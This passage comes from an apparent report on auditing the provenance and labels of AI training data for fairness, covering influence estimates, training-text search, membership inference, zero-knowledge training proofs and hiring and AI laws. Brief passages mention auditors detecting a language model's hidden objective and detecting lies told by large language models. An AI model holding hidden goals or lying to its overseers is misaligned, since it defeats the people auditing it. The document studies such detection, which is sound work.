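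When one developer repackages another's dataset, its restrictions are no longer visible, and information about labels can be lost the same way. The most common entry for the model that generated a synthetic text dataset was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15.0%. That entry is too vague for an auditor who wants to test the model for traits it might have passed on.

Readers can learn little about how people labelled a dataset from its licence and source. The tweets that Sap and colleagues studied could have had the same biased labels even if their licence and source had been fully documented. Both audits recorded which organisations created each dataset, and the second also recorded those organisations' countries, but a university in California may hire raters in other countries. Neither audit covered raters' instructions or votes.

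Industry standards may also leave out individual judgments. OASIS, a standards organisation, has set up a committee with members such as Microsoft and Red Hat to write a cross-industry standard for data provenance. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the baseline information in such a standard, including the source, dates, method, storage location and licence. These fields would help a company decide whether it may use a dataset, but none of them records individual judgments.

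### Data that never came to exist

All these methods start with data that somebody collected, so a PROV record for Post 17 cannot include the posts that the search terms missed. In November, *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) proposed keeping a record of such absences, called *exclusion provenance*. It documents why nobody measured an outcome, or why the result is unavailable.

In drug discovery, chemists discard many molecules before testing them, often because part of the structure looks dangerous. A model that predicts safety is trained only on the molecules that were tested. If a generative model proposes molecules like the discarded ones, the safety model's predictions for them will be based on little or no evidence, even though its test scores have not fallen.

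Dunn and Beltran give a hypothetical example in which molecules with a certain warning sign made up 8% of past proposals but only 1% of those that received a full evaluation. They make up 15% of a new generative model's proposals, so their share has slightly less than doubled. A researcher who had only the evaluated molecules would compare 15% with 1% and see a fifteenfold rise. To get the right answer, the researcher needs a record of what chemists proposed and then abandoned.

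They split the difference between a model's error in its new use and its measured error into three parts:

error in new use − measured error = effect of new conditions + effect of new candidates + effect of past selection.

The equation is true by definition, but nobody can calculate its parts from the surviving data alone. If a rule always prevented testing, reweighting cannot help either, because there are no tested cases to give more weight to.

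The audit they propose counts the candidates at each stage and links each exclusion to a dated rule or finding. It separates safety reasons from others, such as a failed synthesis or a commercial decision. It also separates outcomes that nobody measured from results that a company has but does not share. An emergency department could do something similar by recording why a patient had no blood culture. The data contain the same 0 whether the clinician thought infection unlikely or the patient left before the test, but only the first reason could reflect how clinicians judge different groups. Simson and colleagues did a little of this when they reported leaving 11 datasets out of their collection for reasons such as doubtful provenance.

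Exclusion records can also show researchers where to look for new evidence. Dunn and Beltran describe a case in which researchers ran two laboratory tests on 51 molecules that a company had abandoned because of liver toxicity. At least one test found a problem in 38 of them. But an exclusion doesn't prove that a molecule was dangerous. The framework is still untested. Dunn and Beltran propose comparing decisions made with and without the exclusion records, on the same budget, and dropping the extra requirements if they don't help.

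### Cost, privacy, secrecy and scale

Storing the records is rarely the main expense. Even at 200 bytes per vote, the 500,000 votes in the larger of Sap and colleagues' two tweet collections would take up only 100 megabytes. People's time costs more, particularly if a developer asks raters or clinicians to explain their decisions. Reconstructing records later costs even more and may be impossible. Mahari and colleagues' volunteers read about 500 papers to find out where the text in their datasets had come from.

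Raters' privacy is a harder problem, since data statements include their demographics. Two genders, five racial groups, three age bands and three levels of education make 90 combinations. A panel of 123 people, like the one behind DICES, would average fewer than two per combination. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might be able to identify the colleague's votes and so learn their opinions on hundreds of sensitive conversations. Replacing names with numbers does not prevent this. Broader categories make it less likely but can hide differences between subgroups. A developer could instead publish the votes without demographics and let approved auditors analyse the full records in a secure system.

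The same arrangement could protect trade secrets. According to Hohensinner and colleagues, the major developers of language models keep their data sources secret for commercial reasons. Dunn and Beltran point out that a record can be useful without being public, and suggest confidential reviews, independent audits and summaries that reveal no individual items. But a detailed record can also help someone sue the developer. Mahari and colleagues say that developers acknowledge fewer of their sources partly because of growing scrutiny over copyright. Some may prefer to keep no record at all, and confidential access would not change that unless a law or a customer required a record.

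Pretraining uses too much text for anyone to check by hand. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, has up to 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read it all. Nobody can describe the author of every page, but a developer can record each page's address, when it was collected, and what each version of each filter removed. The developer can also run each filter on samples of text in different dialects and compare how much it removes from each, much as mlinspect compares groups of patients.

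Most of this text has no human labels, so there are no votes to preserve. Human-labeled datasets are far smaller. One widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, from the AI company Anthropic, has about 161,000 dialogues, few enough for its creators to keep a record like Post 17's for each one.

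## Inferring or proving which data a model was trained on

If nobody kept a record like Post 17's, or an auditor has no reason to trust it, the remaining evidence is the model itself and whatever data the developer will show. As Hohensinner and colleagues point out, a model's parameters do not link back to its training data. Researchers have therefore developed indirect ways to connect the two:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
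|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | Training data, model parameters and a fairness measure | Each training example's estimated effect on a gap |
| Text search | The full training text and a passage the model wrote | Training documents with the same wording |
| Membership or dataset inference | Suspected training texts, similar texts known to be absent, and the model's probabilities | Statistical evidence that the model trained on the suspected texts |
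| Distributional fingerprint | A dataset and a large sample of the model's answers | Statistical evidence that the model learned from data of that kind |
| Training proof | A developer who prepared for the proof before training | Near-certainty that a particular dataset produced the model |

All these methods concern which data the developer used. To learn how people produced the labels, an auditor must still examine the data or question the labelers.

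### Tracing a gap to training examples

An influence estimate predicts how much a fairness gap would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. Retraining once per example would give exact answers but take far too long, so the estimate uses calculus to approximate the change.

Let θ be the model's parameters and ℓ(z) its loss on example z, meaning how badly it predicts that example's label. Training on n examples finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

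(1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ) + ε ℓ(z).

At the lowest point, the gradient of this expression is zero. (The gradient, written ∇, lists the slopes with respect to every parameter.) If the parameters move by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of the average loss changes from zero to about H·Δθ, where H is the Hessian, the table of the average loss's second derivatives. The new lowest point therefore satisfies

H·Δθ + ε ∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹·∇ℓ(z).

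Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, which cancels its share of the average. If F is the fairness gap and ∇F is its gradient with respect to the parameters, then

change in F ≈ (1/n) · ∇F · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z).

A negative result means that removing z would narrow the gap.

For example, a very simple model of the hospital network's patients gives everyone in a group the same score. In group 1, 400 of 1,000 patients have a recorded need, and in group 2, 200 of 1,000 do, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.2 and the gap F is 0.2. The loss is half the squared difference between score and label. For a group 2 patient with the label 0, the slope of the loss is 0.2. H⁻¹ multiplies this by 2, because group 2 is half the data, and ∇F is −1, because raising group 2's score narrows the gap. The estimated change in the gap from removing this patient is (1/2,000) × (−1) × 2 × 0.2 = −0.0002. Removing the patient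 and recalculating gives a change of −0.0002002.

A similar formula estimates the effect of changing a label. Correcting one false 0 in group 2 would narrow the gap by 0.001, five times as much as deleting the record, and correcting all 200 false zeros would close it. But the estimates are identical for all 800 zeros in the group, so the auditor cannot use them to find the 200 false ones. In a model with more inputs, the estimates would differ between patients but would still measure only a label's effect on the gap, not whether the label is true.

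Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested whether influential examples tend to have wrong labels. They flipped 10–30% of the training labels at random, trained models on the altered data, and ranked the examples by their influence on calibration error. Among the top 50 examples in each ranking, their method was 10–40% better than the alternatives at finding flipped labels. Ranking examples by their loss worked poorly, possibly because a model can memorize a wrong label and then predict it well. In another experiment, with 20% of the labels wrong, they reversed the labels of the most influential fifth of the examples and trained a little longer. Calibration improved in every group, with the largest improvement in the smallest group.

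These results come from favourable conditions. The errors were random, whereas the hospital's errors are concentrated in one group. The researchers also measured calibration against test labels they treated as correct. When they flipped 10% of the test labels in an income dataset, the measured calibration error changed by at least 20%.

If the labels used to compute F are biased, an influence estimate explains the wrong gap. In the hospital's earlier audit, F was zero on the recorded labels, so there was no disparity to trace, although the model was missing far more patients in group 2. If the auditor instead tried to explain why fewer of the flagged patients in group 2 had a recorded need, the estimates would probably identify examples that raised group 2's scores. Removing those examples would make the model miss even more of the group's patients. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of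 Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) used influence to choose a subset of the training data. Training on that subset reduced fairness violations with some loss of accuracy, but biased labels could distort both measurements.

An auditor with good records could add up the influence of all the labels from one rater. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by De-Arteaga and colleagues that estimated raters' effects on a model's predictions in this way. The calculation can show that a rater influenced the model, but finding out why would require looking at the rater's instructions and decisions.

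The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks in general. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider influence estimates intractable for training data with trillions of tokens.

### Searching the training text

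Liu and colleagues built a faster tool, OLMoTrace, for the OLMo family of language models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. OLMoTrace looks for passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training text. For the largest OLMo model, that text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because the researchers sorted the training text in advance. They treated the text from each position onwards as one entry and put all the entries in dictionary order. To find the longest match beginning at a word of the answer, the software looks up where the answer from that word onwards would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match. The software does this for every word of the answer at once and discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

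The tool then keeps the passages that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it keeps up to 23 passages. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they match the whole conversation. The search took 4.46 seconds on average. A language model rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

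Liu and colleagues warn that a document that matches a model's answer did not necessarily cause it. Suppose a chatbot rejects a job applicant with a foreign name, saying she "may not be the right fit for our team". The model could have learned that phrase from any of the thousands of rejection letters that might contain it and have nothing to do with names, so deleting the ten matching documents displayed would probably change nothing. What the model learned about foreign names could come from documents that share no wording with its answer. Establishing a cause requires comparing the model with one trained without the suspected documents, and an influence estimate approximates that comparison.

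Small changes in wording can also hide the true source of a passage. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name interrupted the match and left only short fragments that many documents shared.

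Text search is most useful to a fairness auditor when a model repeats a distinctive claim, such as a false statement about an ethnic group. The auditor can often follow a match to the original web page and see who wrote the claim and in what context. The search also covers data from the later stages of training, where developers add examples of good answers and people's preferences. But an auditor cannot use it to explain a risk score of 0.2 or the single word "toxic", and it would find nothing useful in the number sequences that pass a preference from one model to another.

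### Detecting training texts from a model's probabilities

Most developers do not publish their training text. An outsider with a particular document can still test whether the model has seen it, a method called *membership inference*. It relies on the tendency of models to predict their training texts better than other texts. A common measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log pₜ),

where L is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is 2.8. Lower values suggest that the model has seen the text. Another measure, Min-K%, uses only the least predictable tokens, since a model that has never seen a text should struggle most with its unusual names and numbers.

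A low perplexity can also mean that the text is easy to predict. Checking for this requires comparable texts that the developer did not use, which are hard to find. BookTection, a popular test set, treats 105 books published by 2021 as training texts and 60 books from 2023 as unseen. A method could appear to detect whether a book was in the training data when it was only detecting the book's age, for example from references to recent events.

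A membership test can also identify the wrong data as training data. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, trained a model on paraphrased conversations from a medical website. A standard membership test, in which lower scores indicate training data, gave the website's conversations an average of 0.411 and conversations written by ChatGPT 0.115. The test wrongly identified the ChatGPT conversations, which the model had never seen, because machine-written text is simpler and therefore easier to predict.

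Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, offer a more careful procedure. They split each document into chunks, because a model may remember only a few passages, and calculate several measures for each chunk. They combine these into one score per document, using a method that lets a few strong passages stand out. They then compare this score with the scores of documents known to be absent from the training data. A document that outscores 99 of 100 such documents is suspicious. When testing many documents, they use a standard correction to limit the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data, for example to 5%.

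*Dataset inference* tests whether a model trained on any of a collection of documents, and it can succeed even when the evidence for each document is weak. Suppose that training on a document raises its score by 0.2 standard deviations on average. No single document would stand out, but the average score of 1,000 suspected documents would differ from that of 1,000 known to be absent from the training data by about 4.5 standard errors, which is very strong evidence of a difference. But the same difference could arise without the model having trained on the suspected documents, if they cover a topic better represented in the training data.

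The error limits that Niu and colleagues prove therefore depend on the comparison documents being *exchangeable* with the suspected ones, meaning that if the model had been trained on neither set, nobody could tell them apart by their scores. One of their tests comes close to this because it uses scientific papers from the Pile, a public training collection whose creators set some papers aside for testing. For a secret training set, the auditor may have to ask the developer which documents it left out. Niu and colleagues also suggest working with the developer to get the labelled examples needed to train their method to combine the measures. A developer with something to hide could answer both requests falsely.

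Finding that a model was trained on a particular dataset can help a fairness auditor if the dataset's flaws are already known. For example, evidence that a chatbot was trained on the tweets and labels that Sap and colleagues studied would be a good reason to test how it judges African American English. If the dataset is undocumented, the auditor learns only that the developer used it.

### Recognising a dataset's style

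A developer who wants to hide the use of a dataset can paraphrase it so that no record matches word for word. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues presented a test for such cases in fine-tuned models. It compares the overall style and content of a model's answers with those of a dataset, and the auditor does not need the model's probabilities.

The auditor first collects a sample of the model's typical output, starting with blank questions or neutral openings such as "however". Questions from the suspected dataset would bias the test, because even a model that wasn't trained on it might answer them in a similar style. The auditor then makes random changes to the answers and uses the results as new prompts.

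Next, the method finds words that are unusually common in the dataset. The relevance of word w is

r(w) = √f(w) × log(f(w) / g(w)),

where f(w) is its frequency in the dataset and g(w) its frequency in general language. A word that makes up 1% of the dataset but only 0.01% of general text scores 0.46, and one that is equally common in both scores zero. The method uses these scores to measure both how similar two sets of texts are in meaning and how much their vocabularies differ. Dividing the similarity by a penalty for different vocabulary gives a final score between 0 and 1. The medical website's conversations and their paraphrases scored 0.994/1.029 = 0.97, while the website's conversations and ChatGPT's scored 0.727/1.238 = 0.59.

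An auditor concludes that the developer used the dataset only if the score for the model's answers exceeds 0.5 by more than sampling error could explain. Huang and colleagues report that, in tests with three language models and medical and legal texts, the method detected 95.62% of cases in which a model had learned from the suspected data, with a false positive rate of 4.38%. It worked even when the developer had paraphrased the data or had used them to train a teacher model, whose knowledge then passed to the audited model.

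The error rates could be higher for new datasets. Huang and colleagues averaged their figures over the range of thresholds at which the method worked well, and they tested only a few unrelated datasets, which were quite different from each other, such as court judgments from Delaware and Arizona. They acknowledge that the evidence weakens when two datasets are very similar or when the suspected data are a small part of a large mixture. Records from two hospitals that use the same forms and coding rules might be impossible to tell apart.

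A positive result also does not identify particular records, because the method is designed to succeed when the auditor has one part of a dataset and the developer trained on another. This makes it less useful for auditing labels than for detecting copying. Two copies of a tweet collection with different toxicity labels would have nearly the same style, even if one set of raters had been much harsher towards one dialect.

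The method might help an auditor estimate how much of the training data came from each source. Huang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of the Delaware and Arizona judgments, with 25%, 50% or 75% from Delaware. Each model's answers scored highest against the reference set with the same mixture. But in some tests the extraction method also recovered more than 20% of the personal details in the data, so an auditor of medical models would have to treat the extracted text as confidential.

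### Proving a training run

A cooperative developer can offer much stronger evidence. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, the statement is that a certain training procedure, applied to a certain dataset, produced the model.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe such a system. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of each example, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the example. For example i, this is

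hash(xᵢ, yᵢ, metaᵢ),

where xᵢ is the input, yᵢ the label, and metaᵢ a description of the source, licence and processing code. The developer hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Publishing this last hash commits the developer to the whole dataset. To show that an example belongs to a dataset of 200,000, the developer needs to supply only 18 other hashes. The developer also publishes hashes of the starting model and the training rules.

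During training, the developer produces a proof for each step that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the changes to the model followed the rules, within a small tolerance for rounding. The software then combines these proofs into one, which anyone can check. The developer can also prove that the training sample respected a quota, such as a maximum share of medical texts, without revealing which examples it included.

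A developer could show provenance auditors a carefully labelled dataset and train the model on another. A proof of training data lets the auditors detect this by hashing the dataset they were shown and checking that the result matches the commitment.

But the proof doesn't check whether the label is correct. For the breathless woman, the developer would hash her file together with the label 0, and the proof would establish that the model learned from that 0. If someone later corrected the label to 1, the hash would change and the corrected dataset would no longer match the proof. A developer could also drop group 2's incomplete records before calculating the first hash, and the proof would be equally valid. *ZKBoost* (2026) formally defines the proof as requiring the developer to know a dataset from which the training procedure yields the model, and sets no condition on whether the labels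 are true. A developer who trains a model on a biased dataset can therefore still produce a valid proof.

Auditors could learn more if they could request calculations on the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the data and model, proves that the model was trained on that data, and later runs calculations for auditors. An auditor might ask for the share of positive labels in each group. If the individual votes existed and the developer had committed to them as well, the auditor could also ask how often raters disagreed about each group's posts. A proof would guarantee that these figures were calculated correctly.

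The time needed to generate proofs limits what developers can prove. Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. Their system covers only LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods, so it does not show what the starting model learned in pretraining. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that Akgül and colleagues give no model size, which makes the system's speed hard to judge. For another system, tested on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues list 122 to 249 seconds per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks.

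*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving a test result instead of the training. The auditor chooses the test data only after the developer has committed to a finished model, so the developer cannot adjust the model to do well on them. The developer then proves the model's score. The auditor can define the score as the difference in loss between two groups, which makes this a fairness audit of a secret model. For a test text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof does not involve the training data, and the auditor's test labels could still be biased.

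Xia and colleagues describe alternatives that require less computation. Special hardware can provide evidence of which program it runs, if the auditor trusts the manufacturer. Several parties can repeat the computation and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest. A developer can also save copies of the model during training so that an auditor can repeat selected parts of the process, though this gives only statistical assurance. All of these methods also depend on the developer's cooperation, and none of them checks the labels.

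### How much more access helps

Even a little more access to a model can reduce the number of cases a fairness audit needs. Pitsiorlas and Sourla compared audits that used only a model's yes-or-no decisions with those that used its scores or its logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into scores. For one model on American census data, audits needed an average of 2,349 cases to reach a verdict on demographic parity with decisions and 708 with logits. On UCI Adult, where the gap between groups was larger, they needed an average of 191 with decisions, 94 with scores and 77 with logits. An auditor can calculate a logit from an unrounded score, so the drop from 94 to 77 must come from how the test uses the numbers, not from extra information.

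Access to a model's internal layers matters more if the developer might cheat. Goyal and colleagues found that these layers added little to estimates of demographic parity gaps, but were decisive when an auditor had to tell whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender might do this to hide discrimination, by returning the answer for a similar applicant from another group. In another test, auditors had to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but further layers added little, and more access sometimes made the results worse for kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training data.

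Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise that, unlike their own work, varied access to training data. Teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's parameters and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model queries did not. Because the successful team had both the parameters and the data, this comparison alone does not show how much the data contributed. A hidden objective is also different from a fairness gap, which an auditor can often measure without training data. A closer test for fairness would be to plant a labelling error that affects one group, give some teams the history of the labels and others only the model, and see which teams could explain the disparity.

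## What laws ask auditors to examine

The law often determines whether an auditor sees how the labels were produced or only the model's decisions. New York City requires statistics about the outputs of hiring software. The European Union and California have rules about training data, but they differ in how much detail they require and who can see it.

### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

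The test is a version of demographic parity that divides rates instead of subtracting them. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the *impact ratio*. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, the most selected group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is

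(170/390) / (412/797) = 0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84.

This ratio is above the traditional four-fifths threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, tells employers in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action whatever the result. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

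The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The lowest ratio in the city's example is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave this group out because it makes up less than 2% of the data.

The example also lists 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown and excludes them from the calculations. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio of 0.84 would fall below 0.8, assuming the white selection rate stayed the same.

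When a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, then 18% of the men and 2% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.11 that the required audit would not report.

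The impact ratio, like any measure of demographic parity, requires no outcome labels, and the auditor does not have to find out what the tool predicts or who judged the past employees in its training data. The published summary must explain the source of the data used for the audit, but that is separate from how the training data were produced. Applicants can ask in writing about the type and source of data collected for the tool, but the law does not mention how those data were labelled. The law also omits age and disability, so an audit that covered only what it requires would not have reported the age gap in Neumark and colleagues' résumé experiment.

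### What the published audits contain

Employers do not have to send their audits to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of them. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications.

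Employers whose audits are missing may still be complying with the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives a software score and an interview equal weight may therefore need no audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Gerchick and colleagues explain that an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), coined its title as a term for this situation.

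The earlier study found that 96% of 386 published impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These figures are compatible because each audit can contain many ratios. If an audit had 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, it would have a 56% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

Missing information makes the ratios hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, more applicants had missing information than had complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits much like those for hidden positives in the hospital example. If x applicants have no recorded group, and a group has n known applicants of whom the tool selected s, its true selection rate lies between

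s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

With these limits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. The city does not let auditors fill the gaps by inferring race or sex, which rules out methods such as BISG.

An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if those employers hired for different jobs. If there are too few real applications, the auditor can use invented ones, as happened in 16% of the reports. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the ratios could not depend on how the tool treated anyone. The summary has to explain where such data came from, but the city sets no standard for their quality.

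### How the city enforced the law

The law allows penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer who used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe more than $500,000. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions when they wrote their paper.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the department told the City Council that her agency lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources to acquire it. She also said it had received few complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance because the complaint system often failed. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller, who reviews public agencies, found that 75% of test calls about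 hiring tools never reached the department.

The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists doubts about the bias auditors' independence and the data among these problems. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which performs these bias audits itself.

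The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complains, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ratios, but employers would still not have to disclose how the training labels were produced.

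### Several verdicts on one model

Audit rules can also disagree about the same predictions. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, trained decision trees on UCI Adult, the dataset with the $50,000 income cut-off. They then applied the New York test and two fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Aequitas. These are some of the results for race, with everyone who was not white in one group:

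| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360: difference in selection rates | −0.072 | No bias |
| AIF360: ratio of selection rates | 1.56 | Bias |
| AIF360: difference in true positive rates | −0.012 | No bias |
| Aequitas: ratio of selection rates | 0.64 | Failed |
| Aequitas: ratio of false negative rates | 1.03 | Passed |
| New York: impact ratio | 0.614 | Bias |

The first two rows compare the same two rates. A difference of 0.072 and a ratio of 1.56 imply that the model predicted a high income for about 20% of white people and 13% of others. As with the Lending Club loans, dividing the rates makes the disparity look much larger than subtracting them. Aequitas divides the same rates in the opposite order and gets 0.64. The New York figure differs slightly because it comes from a separate part of the data. The law sets no pass mark, so the verdict of "bias" is the researchers' own.

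Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that auditors should also compare the training data, the data from the system in use and the population it serves. They give the example of an employer that selects 50 of 100 men and one of two women. The impact ratio is 1.00, but an auditor who looked at the population would ask why only two women had applied. In another example, a company is known for not hiring women, so only very strong female candidates apply. If the company then accepts men and women at equal rates, it holds women to a higher standard, but the output test shows no disparity.

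Their own audit of UCI Adult found that white people and men were over-represented and that the labels differed more between groups than the model's predictions did. They conclude that the data should be disqualified unless someone can justify the disparities. That conclusion is too strong for the labels, because men did earn more than women in 1994 and accurate records would also show a disparity. The audit also compares a 1994 survey of people with jobs to the whole population in a recent census, which is an imperfect comparison. Two of the three researchers work for Eticas, which develops auditing software based on this approach.

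The wider comparison can tell an auditor where to look, but explaining a disparity in the labels still requires the history of the data.

### Data governance under Article 10

The EU's AI Act requires a history of how data were produced for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 10 applies to the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a model, so it covers an auditor's reference labels as well as the training labels if both come from the provider. Providers must have suitable practices for "data collection processes and the origin of data" and for "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation".

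They must also state their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". For the health-cost model, this would mean stating the mistaken assumption that cost represented need. They must examine the data for possible biases that could lead to discrimination, address those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

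Article 10 does not specify how much detail to keep. A hospital network could describe its majority vote of three clinicians without saving each clinician's answer, and an authority would have to decide whether that was adequate. The technical documents the Act requires must cover the origin of the data and the labelling procedures, but they are for authorities, not the public. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance. The Act therefore requires providers to document much of what a provenance auditor would want to see, but it gives independent auditors no general right to see it.

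These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law postponed the duties by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, so they now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

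Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed its requirements. The delay also poses a risk for provenance audits, because providers who do not save raters' separate answers now may be unable to reconstruct them in 2027.

European privacy law can prevent an auditor from measuring bias because it generally restricts the use of data on race, health and other sensitive characteristics. As originally adopted, Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if alternatives such as synthetic or anonymous data were not enough. Providers had to limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it sought to extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations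 that use them. An auditor with such data would not face the problem of missing data that makes New York's ratios so uncertain.

### Public summaries of training data

California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted material. The developer must also describe the types of labels in any labelled data and state whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why.

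The AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must publish a summary of the training content using a template from the European Commission. The template covers the main public datasets, the most heavily used websites, and licensed, user-supplied and machine-generated data. Its section on data processing is mainly about respecting copyright and removing illegal content. According to the Act's introductory text, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help people such as copyright holders.

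An outsider could not learn from these required summaries how raters' judgments became labels. Suppose a developer trained a chatbot on the first tweet collection that Sap and colleagues studied. Under AB 2013, the developer could name the collection, list its labels ("hate speech", "offensive" and "neither") and mention that it had removed duplicates. Readers would not learn that the workers who labelled the tweets saw no information about dialect, or how the collection's creators merged the workers' answers. Readers who recognised the collection could look up the research on it and decide to test the chatbot on African American English. If the dataset were unpublished, they would have no such research to look up.

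Both rules also leave out many of the models for which biased labels have done the most documented harm. Programs that predict health costs or rearrest, for example, are usually neither generative nor general-purpose.

### What each kind of rule is good for

| Rule | Evidence required | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | The public |
| Article 10 of the AI Act | Practices for collecting, labelling and merging data; examination for bias | The provider and authorities |
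| EU training summary | Main sources and some processing of general-purpose models' data | The public |
| AB 2013 | Summary of datasets, including types of labels | The public |

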